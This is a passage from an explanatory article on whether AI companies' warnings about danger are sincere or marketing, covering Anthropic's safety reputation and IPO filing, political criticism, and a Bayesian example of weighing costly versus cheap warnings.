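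Users can also ask a chatbot about its own safety, which they can't do with a car. If a worried user asks it whether a critical report is fair, the answer comes from a product whose maker has a stake in the verdict. The answer could still be accurate, but it is not an independent second opinion.

### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them seem powerful, even though it may seem that the companies' financial interest lies in calling them safe. Sun told Qureshi that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is "just marketing".

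Anthropic benefits from its reputation for caution. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. The reputation also attracts staff. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in protest, had joined because of it, according to The State of AI. Anthropic responded to his criticism by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

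But warning about danger also draws criticism. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing". *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程* (李) reports that Moreno saw a contradiction in inviting ordinary Americans to share in Anthropic's growth while warning that AI might wipe them out. For an investor there is no contradiction, because the chance of extinction reduces the expected return on every investment equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them. It is harder to say whether people who believe such a warning should be building the technology at all.

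Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its positions on safety could bring "political backlash", including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. A company interested only in sales might have toned down its warnings, although Anthropic may have judged that they still attracted more customers than they drove away.

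A warning can be sincere and still help sales, so outsiders learn more by asking whether the company would have issued it without a real danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's new model is seriously dangerous. The company would issue a general warning about AI 80 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise the outsider's estimate only to 13 percent. Suppose the company instead admits to a specific fault and delays the model's release, which it would do 20 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 2 percent if it were not. The estimate should then rise to 53 percent. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was this stronger kind of evidence.

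Sun herself asks people with different interests, including academics, officials, members of both political parties and independent experts. When many of them agree about a danger, as they do about some cyber and biological risks, she thinks it is probably not hype. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same company's test results, as Theranos's backers relied on the same forged reports.

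An AI company may gain financially by describing AI in general as dangerous, its rivals as careless and its own models as safe. Researchers who asked shareholders only about "AI risk" could miss the resulting bias, because a shareholder who is alarmed about the industry might still trust one company too much. They could learn more by asking staff and shareholders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to estimate the chance of a serious accident at each of the three. If each group rated its own company the safest, at most one could be right. To allow for self-selection, the researchers would also need to survey people about to join the companies or buy their shares.
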